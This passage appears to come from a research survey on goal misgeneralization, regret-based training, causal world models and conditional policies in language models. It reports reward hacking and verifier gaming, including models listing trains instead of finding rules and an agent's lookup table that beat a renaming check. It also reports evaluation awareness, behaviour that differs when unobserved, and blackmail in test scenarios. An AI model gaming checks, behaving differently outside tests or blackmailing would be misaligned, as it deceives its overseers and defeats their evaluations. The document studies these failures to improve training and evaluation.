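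Each training batch used 256 mazes, and a run on either cheese task lasted 200 million steps. At a rate of 0.001%, the generator would have produced only about 16 distinguishing mazes in a whole run of domain randomization or ACCEL. ACCEL could keep those mazes and make edited copies, while domain randomization used each one only once.

Two further measurements support the explanation that the mice had learned the wrong goal. The mice that failed still did well in non-distinguishing mazes, so they could navigate. In distinguishing mazes, they scored highly on the proxy goal of reaching the corner or the dish. In the third task, the researchers counted keys instead. A mouse carrying more than three keys was probably hoarding, since there were at most three chests available.

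In every case except keys and chests with estimated regret, the regret-based methods trained on distinguishing mazes more often than the generator produced them.

### What the theorem on averages leaves out

The shares in the table depend on the experimental setup. In the dish task, the researchers deliberately made the dish conspicuous. The mouse's network receives the maze as a stack of grids, and six grids marked the dish while one marked the cheese. When the researchers used only one grid for the dish, every method was fairly resistant to learning the wrong goal, even when distinguishing mazes were rare. Adding dish grids made domain randomization much more likely to produce dish-seekers but had little effect on the regret-based methods.

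The first theorem can't explain this, because extra grids change which goal is easier for the network to learn, not the share of distinguishing mazes or the reward. So a developer can't assume that 10%, or the 2% that was enough in CoinRun, is a safe share for another system. The regret-based methods were less sensitive to the extra grids, probably because a dish-seeking mouse has high regret in a distinguishing maze regardless of why it prefers dishes.

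### Why ACCEL did worse than random mazes with keys and chests

With estimated regret, ACCEL scored below domain randomization in the third task. The estimate depends on the mouse having done well in a maze at least once. A mouse will sometimes do well by luck in a maze with ten chests but rarely in one with three, so the highest recorded return in three-chest mazes stays low and they appear to offer little room for improvement. The estimate therefore favoured the wrong mazes, and ACCEL's edits then made more of them. Replay, which can't make copies, was affected less.

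The small loss of reward from delay probably added to the difficulty. With training's discount factor of 0.999, opening a chest 50 steps late reduces its reward by only about 5%. Hoarding keys greatly reduces the reward mainly when the episode ends, after 128 steps, before the mouse has opened the chests. By contrast, a mouse that runs to the corner and stays there loses the whole reward.

Using exact regret solved the problem, so the objective itself was not the cause. Abdel Sadek and colleagues are hopeful that regret-based training will improve as AI does, because more capable systems should be better at finding environments where a policy fails. The keys-and-chests result is a reason for caution, because the more flexible adversary did more damage there when its estimates were wrong.

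### Longer training, freer edits and blind spots

A simpler way to give a mouse more experience of rare mazes is to train it for longer. The researchers tried this in the dish task, where domain randomization had done best. When distinguishing mazes made up 0.1% of the total, domain randomization gradually stopped producing dish-seekers after 200 million steps. This fits the first theorem, since longer training should shrink the margin $\varepsilon$. Extra training helped less as the share of distinguishing mazes fell. Even after 1.5 billion steps, domain randomization had not matched what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

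The regret-based methods take longer per step of learning because they also run the policy in mazes to score them. On one A100 graphics processor, a run took about 80 minutes in the two cheese tasks, compared with 40 for domain randomization, and 110 minutes compared with 60 with keys and chests. At the same speed, 1.5 billion steps of domain randomization would take about five hours, so the regret-based methods were the faster way to get the right goal in the dish task.

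No amount of replay can help if the generator never produces a distinguishing maze. To test whether edits could supply the missing mazes, the researchers compared four versions of ACCEL, each making 12 small changes at a time:

- The version in the main experiments never changed a maze's kind, so copies of a distinguishing maze stayed distinguishing.
- A second version chose the kind afresh at the end of each series of edits, using the generator's own proportions. At low shares, this nearly always put the cheese back in the corner, and the version did worse than the first.
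- A third version mixed the two approaches and generally scored between them.
- A fourth moved the cheese to a random square every time. It filled its buffer with distinguishing mazes even when the generator produced none.

The fourth version shows that the outcome depends heavily on what the search is allowed to change. Nobody has to suspect that mice may prefer corners, but the edits must be able to move the cheese.

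Another experiment tested a case the theorem doesn't cover. The researchers restricted the cheese in the distinguishing training mazes to a square region around the corner, then tested the mice with cheese anywhere in the maze. Domain randomization did badly whatever the size of the region. The regret-based methods sometimes produced mice that found cheese outside the region, so what they learned can extend somewhat past the training set.

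A trained mouse can also do poorly in some mazes within the set. For one mouse from each training setup in the corner task, the researchers fixed the walls and the starting square and moved the cheese through 122 positions. Mice trained with more advanced methods or a larger share of distinguishing mazes succeeded at more positions, but some still did poorly at certain ones. A high average over 256 random mazes can hide these failures. The failures also suggest that "the mouse has learned to seek cheese" is only an approximate description of what the network does.

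### What the guarantee covers

The second theorem's bound, like any worst-case score, covers only behaviour within the set of environments. If the cheese is yellow in every maze, regret is the same whether the agent's goal is "go to the cheese" or "go to the yellow thing".

Friedl and colleagues' result on ambiguous training also applies here, because an exact minimax regret policy is optimal in every environment in the set. The result still holds when policies are chosen by regret, because regret depends only on behaviour. It might not hold for a method that also used feedback on how the network represents its task, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability tools to provide that feedback.

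The theorem also assumes the reward is correct, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the reward may be wrong in the rare environments that distinguish the two goals. They suggest that future methods could treat the intended goal as uncertain in those environments and reward cautious behaviour. For cases where no distinguishing environment is available before deployment, they point to research on agents that notice an unfamiliar situation and ask an expert for help.

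The bound weakens if the policy can't tell which environment it is in. Some regret is then unavoidable, as in Beukman and colleagues' T-shaped mazes. The adjusted bound is $\varepsilon + g$, where $g$ is the lowest achievable highest regret over the whole set minus the regret that no policy can avoid in deployment:

$$g = \min_\pi \max_e G(\pi; e) \;-\; \min_\pi \sum_e q(e)\,G(\pi; e)$$

With the T-mazes in the set, the first term is 1. If deployment consists of equal numbers of the two T-mazes, the second term is also 1, so $g$ is 0 and the guarantee is as strong as before. If deployment consists only of ordinary mazes, where a policy could have zero regret, $g$ is 1. A mouse can earn at most 0.9 in those mazes, so the bound holds even if the mouse fails in all of them. Beukman and colleagues' refinement is meant for this case.

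Regret also doesn't measure how much harm a shortfall does. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) list the minimax regret experiments among studies that measure performance against the best possible result. They argue that such measures can't separate a disappointing outcome from a disastrous one. They propose two other reference points. The *baseline value* is the value of what happens if nobody deploys the agent, and the *orthogonal value* is the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want.

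In Marklund and colleagues' grid example, the world's state is a square on a grid, and people have already moved it close to a square they like and keep moving it closer. The baseline value is about 7.8, the orthogonal value is 0, and no policy can earn more than 10. An agent that earns 7 has a regret of at most 3, but people would have been better off without it. By the paper's measure, it is about a tenth of the way from the baseline to catastrophe. If the baseline had been 5, the same agent would have been an improvement, but minimizing the highest regret treats the two cases alike.

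### Goals that survive later training

The mice in these experiments trained against the same kind of search throughout. Developers of large AI systems usually train in stages and might add worst-case training only at the end, when the system may already have acquired a proxy goal. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studies what happens to a goal learned early in training when the reward changes.

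Brown and Young trained agents in 8-by-8 mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents trained on only one object. Another 96 trained on one object for 3 million steps, then for 3 million more on either the same object or a different one. They then placed two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. Pairing 24 kinds of object gave 276 test environments, and each agent ran 100 episodes in each.

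Training had not taught the agents how to choose between two objects, but their choices were fairly consistent. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score similar to a chess rating. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the preferred object in about 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

The scores showed that early goals persisted. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, though neither earned any reward in the second stage. Across all the two-stage agents, features that appeared only in the first goal scored much higher than they did in similar agents never trained on them.

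When the two goals shared a feature, training on the first also hindered learning the second. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses came to value red more, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained on red crosses alone.

Brown and Young describe both effects with a small model. A list of weights $w$ stands for what the agent values, $\phi$ marks the features of the current goal, and a fitted matrix $S$ captures how strongly each feature drives learning. The goal's value is $\phi \cdot S w$. When the goal is the only object in the maze, training to convergence changes the weights to

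$$w' = w + \frac{1/\tau - \phi \cdot S w}{\lVert S^{\top}\phi \rVert^2}\; S^{\top}\phi$$

Here $\tau$ is a fitted constant, and $1/\tau$ is about 1.43. Training raises the goal's value to that level and then stops.

Suppose that every feature counts equally, none affects another, and all weights start at zero. Training on blue diamonds gives "blue" and "diamond" weights of about 0.72 each. Training on red crosses then gives "red" and "cross" the same weights without lowering the first two, so the agent values blue diamonds as much as red crosses. If the first goal was a red diamond instead, red crosses already have half their target value when the second stage begins. The remaining 0.72 is split between their two features, so "cross" ends at only 0.36 and "red" rises to 1.07.

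The full model, which had 57 fitted parameters, predicted the choices of 298 agents, including some trained with a second, worthless object in the maze. Its average prediction error was 0.151, compared with 0.204 for a version that used only the last goal and 0.368 for random guessing. A version that used both goals but not their order had an error of 0.153, so order explains little of the overall variation. Brown and Young used one network design and trained each agent only once, although the many similar combinations partly make up for this.

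They didn't test worst-case training. In the mazes behind the persistence result, the second stage contained only the new object and no blue diamonds, so going for blue diamonds couldn't reduce the agent's reward. The model gives a different prediction if the old object is present. In the simplified example, an agent starting to train on red crosses, with a blue diamond also in every maze, would at first choose the diamond 68% of the time. Each update would then lower the diamond's value about 80% as fast as it raised the cross's.

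This suggests that worst-case training added late can remove an earlier goal only if its environments put that goal in conflict with the intended one. More training in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the corner would leave a corner-seeker unchanged, or even strengthen its habit. Searching for high regret helps because a corner-seeker has almost no regret in those mazes, so the search would skip them. But the search still has to find mazes where the corner is the wrong place to go and estimate their regret correctly. A direct test would be to use ACCEL to continue training mice that domain randomization has already turned into corner-seekers.

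## Ignoring an incidental feature or recognizing the environment

Developers train a policy in varied environments, hoping it will learn to ignore incidental features. But the policy can also do well in every training environment by identifying which one it is in and applying a rule that works there.

Suppose a mouse trains in two kinds of maze. In mazes with grey walls the cheese is always in the top-left corner, and in mazes with white walls it is always in the bottom-right corner. The last column of the table describes a maze that never appears in training.

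| Mouse | Grey walls, cheese top left | White walls, cheese bottom right | Lowest return in training | Grey walls, cheese bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner-runner: always goes to the top left | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheese-seeker: looks for the cheese | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Colour-reader: checks the walls, then goes to the usual corner | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Worst-case training rules out the corner-runner, but it can't separate the cheese-seeker from the colour-reader, because the two have the same lowest return, highest regret and average return. Invariant risk minimization wouldn't separate them either, because the link between wall colour and corner is the same in both kinds of maze. Wall colour helps the mouse in every training environment because the mouse can use it to recognize which kind of maze it is in.

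Adding more environments makes some forms of recognition harder to learn. With two maze colours, a policy that uses colour to locate the cheese needs two rules. With 10,000 mazes that each have their own colour and cheese position, it would need 10,000 rules, and learning to look for the cheese is probably easier. Adding mazes doesn't help if all the training mazes share a mark that other mazes lack. A policy that seeks cheese when it sees the mark and does something else otherwise needs only one extra rule, however many mazes there are.

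### Tasks that require recognition

Developers can't simply penalize an agent for recognizing its environment, because some tasks are impossible otherwise. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) study an agent that must act well in several environments without being told which one it is in. Their test environment, ForkWorld, is a corridor that ends in a fork, with one arm going up and the other down. The agent observes its position and which arm it should reach. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the end of that arm and loses 0.01 per step. In one version the controls work normally, and in the other "up" and "down" are swapped. Nothing in the corridor reveals the version, so the agent has to try a move at the fork and remember what happened.

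Yamin and colleagues prove that an agent that comes close to the best return in both versions must have different memories at the fork. The general theorem covers any two environments that require different actions in the same state. Suppose every near-optimal policy reaches that state with probability at least $\rho$, at step $t_1$ in one environment and $t_2$ in the other, and a wrong action there costs at least $g$. If the agent's return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best in both environments, then

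$$\text{TV} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{\rho\,\gamma^{t_1} g} - \frac{\varepsilon}{\rho\,\gamma^{t_2} g}$$

TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of the agent's memory in the two environments, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Suppose the agent always reaches the state at step 10, a wrong action carries a penalty of 0.5, the discount factor is 0.99 and the agent falls 0.02 short of the best return. The distance is then at least 0.91, so an observer could correctly identify the environment from the agent's memory about 96% of the time.

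Yamin and colleagues trained several agents in ForkWorld, then tried to predict the version from each agent's internal state using a linear classifier.

| Agent | Success rate | Version identified on later visits to the fork |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.19 | 50% |
| Short window of recent states and actions | 0.88 | 97% |
| Recurrent network, sees states | 0.75 | 97% |
| Recurrent network, sees states and actions | 0.78 | 100% |
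| No memory, but receives the version as an input | 1.00 | – |

On the first visit to the fork, the classifier did no better than chance for any agent that didn't receive the version as an input. The agent without memory scored below the 0.5 it could have earned by always picking the same action. Yamin and colleagues attribute this to contradictory updates, since the same observation called for opposite actions in the two versions. The agent often hesitated at the fork until time ran out.

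Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves a similar result for agents whose regret is low only on average. Each task is a bet on whether some event will follow a given sequence of actions. Consider pairs of histories that end in the same observation but call for opposite bets, each with a chance of winning of at least $\tfrac12 + m$. If the agent loses an average share $\bar\delta$ of the best achievable success rate, its memory can be identical for both histories in at most a share

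$$\frac{\bar\delta\,(1 + 2m)}{2m}$$

of the tested cases. With $m = 0.25$ and an average loss of 5%, that is 15%. Nayebi points out that no theorem of this kind can force an agent to track a distinction that its tasks never test.

Training across environments that truly differ therefore rewards an agent for identifying which environment it is in. This ability is useful and often necessary, but these theorems do not imply that it is limited to differences that matter for the task. An agent that has learned to detect swapped controls might also learn to detect wall colours.

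### Reconstructing a causal model from a policy

The colour-reader can succeed because wall colour and cheese position always change together in training. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) examines what an agent must have learned if it can cope when each part of its environment changes separately.

A *causal model* describes which variables in an environment influence which others, and how probable each variable's values are given the values of its direct causes. An *intervention* changes a variable from outside, for example by fixing its value or moving an object a set distance. Richens and Everitt consider interventions on every variable and random mixtures of them. They prove that if an agent has low regret under all of these, its policy contains enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that influences the reward. The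 reconstruction is exact for almost all tasks if the regret is zero. When the regret is small, the errors in the probabilities grow roughly in proportion to it, and the reconstruction may miss weak causal links.

Their proof finds the point at which the agent's decision changes. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had some treatment and must make good decisions there without experimenting. The numbers below are invented.

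Suppose the doctor must decide whether to give an antibiotic without examining the patient. It is worth 4 if the patient is infected and −1 if not, and withholding it is worth 0. An observer who knows these values wants to find $p$, the doctor's estimate of the infection rate among patients who have taken a certain drug:

1. The observer describes a ward where everyone has taken the drug. The doctor gives the antibiotic.
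2. The observer describes a ward where nobody is infected. The doctor withholds it.
3. The observer describes wards where a share $q$ of patients come from the first group and the rest from the second, and finds the $q$ at which the doctor switches.

At the switching point, the two decisions are equally good:

$$q\,(5p - 1) - (1 - q) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{1}{5q}$$

If the doctor switches at $q = 0.4$, then $p = 0.5$. Suppose the doctor is asked the same questions about patients who were prevented from taking the drug and switches at $q = 0.25$, so that $p = 0.8$. The observer can conclude that the drug lowers the infection rate from 80% to 50%, although the doctor never stated either number. The observer can recover the rest of the causal model by repeating the procedure for other variables, starting with those closest to the reward.

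If the doctor's decisions aren't quite optimal, the observer's estimate of $p$ becomes less precise. A doctor with a regret of up to 0.1 could switch anywhere between $q = 0.36$ and $q = 0.44$, so the estimate could be anywhere from about 0.45 to 0.56.

In the mouse's mazes, the corresponding interventions change either the wall colour or the cheese's position and leave the other fixed. The colour-reader has a regret of 1 under either intervention, so it doesn't meet the theorem's condition. Two training environments that change both variables together are far too few.

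### Assumptions about the agent

The theorem assumes that whoever reconstructs the model knows the utility function, which serves as the reward. It also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't change any part of the environment that affects the reward. Labelling a photograph fits this assumption, but a mouse walking through a maze doesn't, because each step changes its position. Finally, the theorem assumes that no single decision is best in every possible environment, because if one were, the agent could ignore its environment.

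The theorem also requires a policy for each intervention, which in the simplest case means that the agent is told what has changed. A post on the Alignment Forum, *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model*, objects that real agents must detect changes through their senses. Richens and Everitt argue that adapting to a known change is easier than adapting to an unknown one, so any knowledge needed for the easier task is also needed for the harder one. This answers the objection to the theorem's logic, but low regret is the harder condition to meet, because few real systems would achieve it under interventions on every variable, even if told what had changed.

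The post also argues that "world model" is a misleading term. An observer can reconstruct a causal model by questioning the agent, but this doesn't prove that the agent consults a separate internal model when it acts.

### What an agent knows and what it pursues

A recovered causal model is evidence of what an agent has learned about its environment, but the theorem doesn't reveal the agent's goal, because the observer has to supply the utility function. *General agents contain world models*, a later paper by Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), explains how an agent's model, goal and policy are related. Planning uses a model and a goal to produce a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning uses a policy and a model to infer the goal. The paper's own method uses a policy and a goal to recover the model.

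A developer who is unsure which goal a policy has learned is therefore missing one of the inputs. Suppose a mouse goes to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere. Its goal might be the cheese, and its model of where cheese tends to be might be wrong, or its goal might be the corner, and its model of where everything is might be accurate. Both explanations fit what it did in that maze.

Knowledge of the environment can serve unintended goals as well as the intended one. Richens and Everitt also prove a converse result, that a complete causal model is enough to work out the best policy for any utility function over the same variables. The doctor's knowledge of how a drug affects infections would be just as useful to someone trying to spread them.

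An agent with low regret under every intervention does the intended task well in all those environments, whatever its goal is. But if no training environment varies whether a developer is watching, the theorem doesn't rule out an agent that understands the task perfectly and does something else when nobody is watching.

### Later versions of the theorem

Researchers have since relaxed most of the assumptions. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions change their environment, such as an industrial robot that moves and transforms products. It also applies the result to step-by-step decisions in which the agent can't observe everything.

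Richens, Abel and colleagues vary the goal instead of the environment. Their agent has to complete sequences of up to $n$ sub-goals, and its success rate on each task is at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable. An observer who gives it many goals and watches its choices can estimate the probability $P$ of any transition between states, with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

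For $P = 0.5$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $n = 51$, the error is at most about 0.105. The researchers prove that an observer can learn nothing about these probabilities from agents that pursue only the immediate outcome of their next action. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the reconstruction was accurate on average even though the agent failed completely at some goals.

They also show that coping with new environments requires more causal knowledge than coping with new goals in one environment. An agent that can predict what follows each of its actions can pursue many goals without knowing which of two simultaneous variables influences the other. But if someone intervenes on one of those variables, the agent needs to know which influences which.

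*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result on varied goals to agents that choose randomly and to environments they can only partly observe. For random policies, the proof requires $\delta$ to be below one half. Nayebi requires low average regret instead of low regret on every task.

Yamin and colleagues remove the description of the environment. They prove that, under extra conditions on what the agent's memory can predict, an observer can recover the local effects of the agent's actions from that memory. At ForkWorld's fork, a small network given the state-only recurrent agent's memory mispredicted the next position 17% of the time, while always guessing the most common outcome was wrong 46% of the time.

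All these extensions concern knowledge. None of them rules out an agent that uses its knowledge to behave differently outside training.

### A language model made of Alice and Bob

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built language models that behave differently outside training. A *conditional policy* behaves one way on some kinds of prompt and another way on others. The researchers wanted to know what reinforcement learning does to a model that already contains several such policies.

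The experiment used multiple-choice science questions with the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" before each one. The questions under the two labels were identical. In the example answers, a character named Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, and a character named Bob does the reverse. Each answer begins with the character's name, so it is easy to see which policy the model is following.

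The experiment had two stages:

1. They trained Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, to imitate 1,500 example answers, half from each character. Afterwards it answered as Alice or Bob with roughly equal probability under either label.
2. They trained it by reinforcement learning on 480 questions, all with label A, and rewarded only correct answers.

Accuracy under label A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, close to the original model's 0.65, but accuracy under label B fell from 0.40 to 0. The model now nearly always answered as Alice, who refuses under label B. Training on label B instead selected Bob, and the model failed under label A.

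The model can't have lost the ability to answer under label B, since the questions are the same. Training changed which policy it followed. The initial 0.40 is higher than expected from a model that refuses about half the time, because the researchers always took the model's most likely answer, which exaggerated small imbalances between the characters. When they sampled answers at random in a preliminary test, accuracy under label A rose from 0.30 to 0.60.

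They explain the result with a simple model in which the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is a weighted mixture of fixed policies:

$$\pi_w(y \mid x) = \sum_i w_i\, \pi_i(y \mid x)$$

If policy $i$ earns an average reward $r_i$ in training and the whole mixture earns $\bar r$, training pushes the weight $w_i$ up or down according to $w_i(r_i - \bar r)$. Policies that earn less than the best eventually disappear. Among policies tied for best, larger weights grow faster.

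The second property affects whether a good policy survives. Suppose the mixture also contained Carol, who answers correctly under both labels, with initial weights of 45% for Alice, 50% for Bob and 5% for Carol. Training on label A would eliminate Bob. Alice and Carol earn the same reward there, but Alice starts with nine times Carol's weight, and in this model her lead would only grow, even though Carol is the better policy.

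Including label B in training would favour Carol over Alice and Bob. But a real network could also succeed under both labels by using the label to decide whether to answer as Alice or as Bob. Both solutions would have the same minimum accuracy, and only a question with a new label could distinguish them.

The pattern didn't depend on the artificial labels. Barzdukas and colleagues repeated the experiment with reading-comprehension questions in place of label A and science questions in place of label B. Training on either kind still reduced accuracy on the other to zero. The effect also appeared in three other language models, one with 27 billion parameters. It appeared again when the two policies differed in the language they reasoned in, English or Chinese, rather than in their names, although the model still occasionally answered questions of the other kind in that version.

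### Six labels and a moving date

A second experiment used six labels, A to F, and all 20 policies that answer questions under three labels and refuse them under the other three. After imitation training, no single policy dominated. The researchers then trained the model on questions with labels A, D and F. Only one policy answers under all three, and the model came to follow it almost exclusively. Accuracy rose to about 60% under those labels and fell to zero under B, C and E.

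Training on three labels instead of one thus gave the model a more precise rule for when to answer, without making it answer everywhere. A system that intends to misbehave only outside training may start out unsure which tasks belong to training, and Barzdukas and colleagues were concerned that varied training could teach it to tell the difference.

The third experiment tested whether regular retraining on recent tasks would help. Each question was labeled with a year from 2024 to 2027. Three policies answered questions up to 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively, and refused later ones. The imitation data came mostly from the policy that stopped at 2024.

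| Stage | Most common policy | Share of answers | Accuracy on 2027 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation training | Answers up to 2024 | 78% | 0 |
| After reinforcement learning on 2025 questions | Answers up to 2025 | 81% | 0 |
| After further reinforcement learning on 2026 questions | Answers up to 2026 | 96% | 0 |

Each round of training fixed the failure it trained on but not the following year's. A developer who checked only the latest year would have found an improvement every time. As one remedy, Barzdukas and colleagues suggest removing signs of the date from prompts, which resembles randomizing a texture so that a robot can't rely on it.

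The researchers deliberately built in these failures. None of the three policies answered 2027 questions, so reinforcement learning had no such policy to strengthen, and none of the 20 policies in the six-label experiment answered under every label. An ordinarily trained network may contain a policy that works everywhere, and that policy may have the largest weight. The experiments show that a network can score highly in training and still fail completely on identical questions, but they don't measure how often this happens when nobody builds it in.

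### Misbehaviour that depends on context

Less contrived failures can also depend on context. Training a language model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it misbehave much more widely, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tests three ways of preventing this: diluting the bad examples with harmless ones, adding harmless training afterwards, and *inoculation prompting*. Inoculation prompting adds instructions during training that ask for the bad behaviour, so that the model learns to treat it as something it does on request.

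Models trained in these ways could score 0% misalignment on standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt contained cues that resembled the bad training examples. The interventions often removed the misbehaviour in ordinary contexts and made it less frequent when the cues were present, but a developer who used only the standard tests would have thought the problem solved. The experiments were small and artificial, like those with Alice and Bob, but here the researchers trained the models on bad behaviour without also teaching them a rule for when to show it.

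Developers can add the cue to their tests if they know what the bad examples looked like, but in a large training run they may not know that there were any.

A complementary approach is to vary the contexts in which a model learns to behave well. In a 2026 post on its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic reports that more diverse training data improved its Claude models' behaviour in *honeypots* (tests that give a model an opportunity to misbehave) that were unlike their training. Adding descriptions of software tools helped even though the model never used the tools in the training examples. A plausible explanation is that the presence of tools no longer distinguished the conversations in which the model had learned to behave well from the tasks in which it acts on its own. Anthropic also credits better example answers, training on documents about the intended values and a diverse set of reinforcement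 learning environments, so variety was only part of the cause.

### Telling tests from real use

A system that recognizes tests could behave well in all of them but differently in real use. Barzdukas and colleagues say there is already extensive evidence that leading language models can distinguish artificial test environments from real use, an ability known as *evaluation awareness*. They also cite reports of models reasoning about whether they are being trained or tested, and about which behaviour the likely grading system would reward.

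A good test result is weaker evidence when a model recognizes the test, because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test would get the same result as one that behaves well everywhere. Recognizing a test doesn't by itself mean that the model will behave worse elsewhere. Results can also differ between familiar and new scenarios. According to another post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, a broad search through new simulated deployments still found concerning behaviour after Anthropic had reported substantial progress on scenarios in which earlier models resorted to blackmail. The models may have learned to handle the familiar scenarios specifically, or the new ones may have tested different weaknesses.

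In worst-case training, every environment in the set may look like a test. If a model can recognize all the environments as artificial, taking the minimum over 10,000 of them is no better than taking it over ten. An adversary that searches for environments with high regret could make recognition easier, since the environments where a policy fails may be strange and rare in real use. Developers can reduce this risk by building environments from records of real use and removing signs that mark them as tests.

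Developers can also look inside the network, as Yamin and colleagues did when they inferred the environment from an agent's memory. If a classifier can distinguish tests from real use by a model's internal state, the model has information that it could use to behave differently in each. To find out whether it does, developers would have to change the part of the internal state that the classifier uses, keep the task the same, and check whether the behaviour changes.

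## Language models trained with varied tasks and verifiers

One way to find out what an answer depends on is to change something that shouldn't matter, keep the task the same and check the answer again. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* with language models trained by *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which a program called a verifier checks each answer and assigns the reward.

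### Listing the trains instead of finding the rule

Each of their tasks describes some trains and their cars, and labels every train as eastbound or westbound. The model has to write a logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The verifier applies the rule to the trains in the task and checks that it gives the correct labels. It doesn't compare the rule with a reference answer, because the same rule can be written in many ways. A model can pass this check without finding any pattern, by writing "train 0 goes east, train 3 goes east" and so on.

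A program detects such lists by renaming every train and car, leaving colours and other properties unchanged, and checking the same answer on the renamed task. A real rule still works, but a list fails because it uses the old names. Helff and colleagues count an answer as a shortcut if it passes the original check but fails the one on the renamed task.

If passing a check earns 1 and failing earns 0, requiring an answer $a$ to pass both is the same as taking the lower of two scores:

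$$r(a) = \min\big(r_{\text{original}}(a),\; r_{\text{renamed}}(a)\big)$$

Averaging the two checks would be weaker than taking their minimum. Suppose a model finds the true rule in 40% of hard tasks. Looking for the rule then earns an expected reward of 0.4 per task, however the two checks are combined. Listing the trains earns 1 under the original check, 0.5 under the average and 0 under the minimum, so of the three, only the minimum rewards looking for the rule more than listing the trains.

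Helff and colleagues ran the test on 1,000 tasks across 20 difficulty levels. Across all models, they found 40 shortcuts in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, produced nearly three quarters of them, so the totals mostly reflect one model. The larger GPT-5 mini produced 0, 32 and 84 shortcuts at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The table covers the 250 hardest tasks, and its last column is the sum of the first two.

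| Model | Rule passed both checks | Shortcut | Accepted by the original check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 24% | 68% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 7% | 30% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0% | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 74% | 77% |

A developer who used the original check alone would rank GPT-5 nano first on these tasks, although it found a working rule in only 3% of them. With more reasoning effort, GPT-5 mini produced more real solutions and more shortcuts.

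Helff and colleagues found no shortcuts in the models they believe were trained without verifiable rewards, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. OpenAI doesn't publish enough about its training to confirm this. Open models allow a more reliable comparison. Olmo 3 32B was trained on verifiable rewards and took no shortcuts, while Olmo 3.1 32B was trained on them for longer and took 13.

### Training with the renamed check

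To test whether the verifier causes the shortcuts, Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps each, one rewarded by the original check and the other by the renamed check. Using the renamed check alone has almost the same effect as using the lower of the two rewards, because a rule that uses no names gets the same result on the original and renamed tasks, and the model can't list names it has never seen.

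In the run trained with the original check, the rewards from the two checks rose together until about step 250. After that, the reward from the original check kept rising while the reward from the renamed check levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a ten-point scale. In the run trained with the renamed check, the gap stayed near zero throughout. Since the runs differed only in the verifier, this is good evidence that the weaker verifier caused the shortcuts. But the experiment covers one small model and one family of tasks, and Helff and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to other kinds of reasoning.

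Some shortcuts were harder to recognize than a plain list. In one task, GPT-5 wrote that a train goes east if it has any of a series of named cars, from car 0_1 to car 10_1. This has the form of a rule but is still a list. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may have created pressure to conceal the shortcut. A simpler explanation is that the model wrote its list as a rule because the prompt asked for one. Either way, a reviewer looking for plain lists would miss it. Renaming the cars exposes both kinds of list because both depend on the original names.

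Renaming wouldn't expose a list that identified each eastbound train by its properties, such as "a short red car followed by a long blue one". Renaming leaves those properties unchanged, so the list would pass both checks and might still fail on new trains. Catching it would require testing it on new trains labelled by the same hidden rule.

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course et al., 2026) describes an exploit that got past a renaming check. The paper's language model, which has 120 billion parameters, was trained to work in teams of agents across 147 environments, one of which asks for a C compiler. The agents could see the test programs and run gcc, an existing compiler, so an agent could record each program's correct output in a table. The environment already guarded against this by grading each compiler again on copies of the programs with different names and spacing.

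The extra condition varied names and spacing, which ruled out simple tables, but one agent built a table that ignored those changes. It gave the right output for all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best genuine compiler scored 289. Deeper changes, such as redundant parentheses and constants written differently, made the table fail on 98.6% of programs. Zarov and colleagues think the only complete fix is to use new programs for every build.

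### The lowest score over several reward models

No program can check whether advice is helpful or a summary is good. For such tasks, developers train a *reward model*, a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which they would prefer. A language model trained against it may learn to produce answers that the reward model overrates. If training continues beyond some point, the predicted reward keeps rising while the answers get worse. Researchers call this *overoptimization*.

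Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models and gave each answer $a$ to a prompt $q$ the lowest of their five scores:

$$R(q, a) = \min_{i} R_i(q, a)$$

An answer then gets a high reward only if every model rates it highly, so one accurate model is enough to block an exploit. The scores below are invented.

| Answer | Five scores | Average | Lowest |
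|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 0.6, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
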